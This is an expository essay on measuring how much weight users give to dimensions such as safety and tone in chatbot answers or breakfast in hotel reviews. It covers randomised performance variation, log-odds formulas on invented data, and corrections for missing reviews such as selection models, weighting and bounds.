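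One version should perform as users expect and another should perform worse. If the researcher instead used one version that was better than expected and one that was equally far below, users might mention the dimension equally often in both, even if they cared about it a great deal, because the deviation would be the same size. She can test better versions separately, since some dimensions matter to users only when the product fails on them.

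The researcher cannot safely vary everything. Participants should judge dangerous advice without following it, and she should tell them afterwards which advice was dangerous. A hotel could serve different breakfasts to real guests, but it would have to use descriptions or videos to study their responses to broken fire alarms.

The researcher splits the participants at random. About four fifths can comment on whatever they like or leave no comment, and the rest rate the answer on every dimension. These ratings show how large each change in performance seemed to people and what those who would normally have stayed silent thought.

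This second group should give an overall rating first. *When the Stars Shine Too Bright* (Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments showing that asking people to rate separate dimensions can move their overall rating up or down. In one of its hypothetical examples, a diner would give a restaurant 2.5 stars overall, but the form first asks her to rate its food (2 stars) and atmosphere (5 stars). Those ratings average 3.5, so they pull her overall rating up. Schneider and colleagues predicted that this wouldn't happen if the overall rating came first.

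A separate panel measures how easy each dimension is to judge. Its members read the same answers and say how clear an idea they have of each answer's quality on each dimension. The main participants shouldn't answer these questions, because doing so would remind them of dimensions they might not otherwise have mentioned. The researcher needs a measure of ease for every version, since a serious fault may be easier to recognise than a small one.

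She also varies the prompt and the audience at random. Some participants see "Any comments?" and others see "What should we improve?" She tells half of them that only the developer will read their comments, and the other half that other users will. Lei, Yin and Zhang write that some reviewers focus on their own experience and others on the people who may read the review. Random assignment puts a similar mix of both kinds of reviewer in each audience group.

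Finally, to test the weights, the researcher asks the same participants some days later to choose between pairs of answers that vary independently in tone, safety and the other dimensions.

The delay helps stop the comments from influencing the choices. Schneider and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment by Bettman and Sujan in which participants saw words related to either creativity or reliability during a task that seemed unrelated to products. They then rated attributes related to those words as more important and preferred products that had them. Someone who has just written about safety might likewise give it more weight than usual in her next choice.

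### Why varying performance helps

In the mention formula, the log-odds that someone comments on dimension i equal b·wᵢ·dᵢ + g·aᵢ − cᵢ, where the last two terms are the comment's usefulness to its audience and the effort it takes. If those two terms are the same at both levels of performance, they cancel when the researcher subtracts one level from the other:

change in log-odds = b·wᵢ × (change in dᵢ)

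She doesn't know b, but b is the same for both dimensions. If the steps in performance are also equal, the ratio of the two changes is the ratio of the weights. The following data are invented.

| Dimension | Mentioned when as expected | Mentioned when one step worse | Log-odds when as expected | Log-odds when one step worse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 50% | 62% | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
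| Safety | 5% | 27% | −2.94 | −0.99 | 1.95 |

Safety has about four times the weight of tone (1.95 ÷ 0.49), even though participants mention tone more often at both levels.

The ratio of four depends on the formula. In percentage points, mentions of safety rise by 22 and mentions of tone by 12, which would suggest a ratio of less than two. The researcher can test the formula by adding a version that is two steps worse on safety. If the formula fits, the log-odds should rise by another 1.95, so about 72 percent of participants should mention safety. If only 40 percent do, the formula doesn't fit and the ratio is unreliable.

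She also needs many participants. With 500 independent comments at each level of each dimension, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 2.3 to 7; with 2,000, it would run from about 3 to 5.3. The smaller study would be enough to show that safety has more weight than tone, but not to estimate precisely how much more. Neither study would measure any one user's weights, because that user would have to comment on a great many answers.

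### How the ratio can mislead

The first assumption is that the steps are comparable. Suppose the unsafe answer moved twice as far along the safety range as the rude answer did along the tone range. Safety would then have only about twice the weight of tone, because the larger step doubled its effect. The participants who rated everything can help reveal this. If their average rating falls by one point for the rude answer and two for the unsafe one, the steps probably weren't equal.

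Participants may also fail to notice a change. If only half noticed that a warning was missing, and the rest mentioned safety at the usual rate of 5 percent, then 49 percent of those who noticed must have mentioned safety to produce the overall 27 percent. Their log-odds of mentioning safety rose by 2.9, so safety would have about six times the weight of tone. The researcher would have to decide whether to measure the weight that users apply in practice or the weight they would apply if they noticed everything.

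The second assumption is that the effort of commenting doesn't depend on the deviation. This is doubtful for safety, since a reader may struggle to say whether an ordinary answer is safe but easily see that mixing two cleaning products is dangerous. If the unsafe version lowers the effort term by 1, only 0.95 of the 1.95 comes from the weight, and safety has about twice the weight of tone instead of four times. The researcher could detect this problem from the panel's answers, but she couldn't work out how much to subtract, because the panel's scale isn't in log-odds. She would do better to redesign the versions until the panel finds them equally easy to judge.

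A comment may also be more useful when the fault is larger. People might mention dangerous advice mainly to warn others. Suppose the change for safety were 1.95 when other users would read the comments but 1.2 when only the developer would. The difference would suggest that people comment partly to warn other users. A warning could also help the developer, so even the 1.2 may not be due to weight alone.

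Differences between participants cause a subtler error. Suppose that when tone is as expected, half the participants mention it 88 percent of the time and the other half 12 percent. The average is 50 percent, as in the table. If a rude answer raises everyone's log-odds of mentioning tone by 1.08, the two rates become about 96 and 29 percent, and the average becomes 62 percent. An analyst using only the averages would calculate a change of 0.49, less than half the true one. If participants hardly differ in how readily they mention safety, its true weight is 1.8 times that of tone, but the averages would make the ratio look larger.

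*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that pooling groups with different starting rates makes an effect look smaller, and that the size of the error depends on how much those rates differ. Statisticians call this the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. In an example from *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022), a treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 5 in each of two groups, but by only 4.1 when the groups are pooled. To reduce the problem, the researcher can ask each participant to comment on several answers and fit a model that gives each participant a separate starting rate.

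### Working with data that already exist

An analyst who has only old reviews can't change how the hotels performed. Statistical corrections can help her estimate what guests thought of the dimensions they left out, and she can use those estimates to derive weights from the overall ratings. But she can't tell from the corrections whether guests who left out breakfast did so because they didn't care about it.

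The simplest correction assumes that the missing evaluations are missing at random. *Effects of Multi-Aspect Online Reviews with Unobserved Confounders* (2021) takes this approach with restaurant reviews. It scores sentiment about food, service, price, ambience and everything else, then fills in the missing scores from the ones reviewers supplied. If people skip a dimension because it was mediocre, the filled-in scores will be too extreme.

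**Selection models** try to allow for this by using two equations, one for what a guest thinks of breakfast and one for whether she comments on it. Unobserved influences, such as her mood, can affect both. In the standard version, which James Heckman developed in the 1970s, the analyst assumes that these influences jointly follow a bell curve. Ideally, the analyst also has a variable that affects whether guests comment but not what they think, such as a reminder that the hotel sent to a random half of them.

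Chakraborty and colleagues applied this approach to Yelp reviews in a published study and reported that their model filled in missing scores better than other common methods. That is encouraging, but a model can predict missing scores well even if its explanation of why people left them out is wrong.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested selection models against known answers, using a Norwegian survey about the labour market during the 2020 lockdown. About half of those invited took part, but official records covered everyone, so the researchers could check each correction. In the records, 57 percent of people had been employed before the lockdown, while the Heckman model estimated 83 percent.

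The model failed because people had different reasons for not taking part. Those who took part only because they were offered money were more likely to have had a job than those who took part without payment. A simple model therefore predicts that people who refused even the money were even more likely to have had one. But some non-participants had never seen the invitation, and they were less likely than participants to have had a job. Dutz and colleagues got closer to the truth with a model that separated the two kinds of non-participants. Reviews may have the same problem, since one guest may decide not to mention fire safety while another never thinks of it.

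The finding also matters for methods that use late replies. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a method that needs data only from respondents, and extrapolates from early and late respondents to people who never responded. A hotel could compare guests who reviewed at once with guests who needed a reminder. The hotel would have to assume that the trend continues among guests who never reply, and the Norwegian data show how wrong such an assumption can be.

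**Inverse-probability weighting** gives more weight to ratings that were less likely to appear. Suppose that of 2,000 hotel guests, 500 had a bad breakfast, 500 an ordinary one and 1,000 an excellent one, and that 80, 35 and 95 percent of them rate it, as in the earlier breakfast example. The hotel receives 400 bad ratings, 175 ordinary ones and 950 excellent ones. Dividing each number by its probability gives the original 500, 500 and 1,000. If the three ratings are worth 1, 3 and 5 stars, the weighting lowers the average from 3.7 to the correct 3.5.

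The analyst has to know these probabilities, and none of them can be zero. If nobody ever rates an ordinary breakfast, there are no such ratings to count more heavily. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) points out that researchers who compare AI models can avoid zero probabilities by choosing some of the comparisons at random. Very small probabilities also cause trouble. A guest with a 1 percent chance of leaving a rating counts as 100 guests, so one unusual opinion can change the result.

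Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the method to two sets of ratings. In the Yahoo music data, users had rated some songs they chose and others picked at random. The researchers used 5 percent of the ratings of random songs to estimate how the chance that a user rated a song depended on their opinion of it. Weighting then reduced the average error in predicting the rest of those ratings from 1.15 to 0.81 stars. In the other set, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had looked at in an online shop and 16 picked at random. Here the researchers estimated the probabilities from characteristics such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86.

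The two sets differ in other ways, but the results suggest that a small random sample is worth collecting. In the Norwegian survey, where the weights came only from people's characteristics, weighting sometimes increased the bias. One estimate of job loss was 2.1 percentage points too high before weighting and 4.6 points too high after.

Without a random sample, outside knowledge about who responds can help. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated users who gave chatbot answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Many combinations of quality and response rates fitted the feedback equally well, just as many combinations of weight and effort fit a mention rate. Models without outside knowledge missed the true share of good answers by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond,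 the error was 4 to 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say companies can get this information from their feedback logs. But the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down in a log also depends on how good the answers were, so a company might need a small survey to separate response rates from quality.

**Bounds** require the fewest assumptions. The analyst works out what the average would be if every missing rating were the lowest possible, and then if every one were the highest. On a scale from 1 to M,

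lowest average = (share who rated × their average) + share missing

highest average = (share who rated × their average) + M × share missing

If 40 percent of guests rate breakfast and give it an average of 4.2 out of 5 stars, the average for all guests lies between 2.28 and 4.68. On a scale from 1 to M, the width of this range is M − 1 times the share of guests who didn't leave a rating, so collecting more reviews narrows the range only if a larger share of guests leaves ratings.

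In the Norwegian survey, such bounds put employment between 30 and 83 percent, a range that contained the true rate but was too wide to be very informative. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) narrows its bounds by using the lowest and highest scores for only some of the missing reviews of scientific papers. If a reviewer submitted no reviews at all, it assumes that the reason had nothing to do with the papers and fills in an average score. An analyst of hotel reviews could similarly separate guests who wrote nothing from guests who wrote a review but left out breakfast.

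Other records of the same experience can narrow the bounds further. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, had language models read 3,300 customer-service conversations from a Chinese online shop. People had rated all the conversations, and the researchers simulated which customers would have left a rating. Adding the models' readings narrowed the bounds by about 89 percent. The readings didn't have to be accurate, but they had to be unrelated to who left a rating among customers with the same true opinion. They met this condition better when a model was asked to act as a neutral auditor and judge whether the problem had been solved than when it was asked to imitate the customer.

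An analyst can also bound a weight by finding the values of the missing scores that would make it largest and smallest. When most scores are missing, the range will often be too wide to show which of two dimensions has more weight.

### Checking the weights

The most important check is whether the weights predict choices that the researcher didn't use to estimate them. She should compare them with two simpler alternatives, the participants' stated weights and equal weights. Suppose the weights from comments and equal weights favour the same answer in 400 of 500 pairs, and participants choose that answer 320 times. In the other 100 pairs, participants choose the answer favoured by the comment weights 70 times. The comment weights therefore predict 78 percent of all choices, and equal weights predict 70 percent. The difference comes entirely from the 100 pairs on which they disagree, so the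 researcher should include many such pairs. If stated weights also predict 78 percent of the choices, the developer could have saved money by asking people for their weights.

The weights should also be stable, which the researcher can test by repeating the study a month later with new answers and some of the same participants. The ratio of the safety weight to the tone weight should be similar under both prompts, even if one prompt produces many more comments.

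The number of dimensions may also matter. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) outlines a test of this using political candidates described by two, four, six, eight or ten attributes. In a second part, some attributes have similar levels, such as ages of 40 and 52. A chatbot developer could use the same design to test whether safety keeps its weight when answers also differ in length and style.

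Finally, two coders should agree on which comments mention each dimension, and neither should know which version the participant saw. A coder who knows that an answer was dangerous may read "I wouldn't trust this" as a comment on safety. Even errors unrelated to the version can distort the ratio, because they affect rare topics more. If coders wrongly find each topic in 5 percent of the comments that don't mention it, the measured rates for safety become about 10 and 31 percent, and those for tone about 53 and 64 percent. The ratio of the weights then falls from four to three.

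The table shows the strongest claim that each kind of data can support.

| Data | Strongest claim | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mention counts from reviews | Reviewers bring up noise more often than breakfast | Coders recognise both topics equally well |
| Open answers from two groups | Business travellers give quiet more weight than families do | Both groups had similar noise, expectations and reasons to comment |
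| Reviews with overall ratings | Among reviewers, complaints about noise go with lower ratings | Reviewers discuss enough of the same dimensions |
| Optional ratings, plus a random sample who rate everything | Guests as a whole are less satisfied with breakfast than the posted ratings suggest | Nearly everyone in the sample responds |
| Search filters | More shoppers ask for free parking than for a gym | Both filters are equally easy to find |
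| Looking time | Guests looked at the price for longer than the breakfast before booking | The eye tracker is accurate enough |
| Best-worst questions | Guests consider quiet more important than breakfast in general | They understand the dimensions in the same way |
| Actual bookings | Price decides between these hotels more than quiet does | Guests noticed both, and the analyst allows for other differences |
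| Conjoint choices | Guests would accept a worse breakfast for a room 10 decibels quieter | The claim stays within the ranges tested |
| Free comments with performance varied at random | Safety has about four times the weight of tone in users' comments | Steps are comparable, and effort and usefulness stay constant |
| The same comments, plus later choices | Safety also has more weight than tone when users choose | The comment weights predict new choices better than equal weights do |
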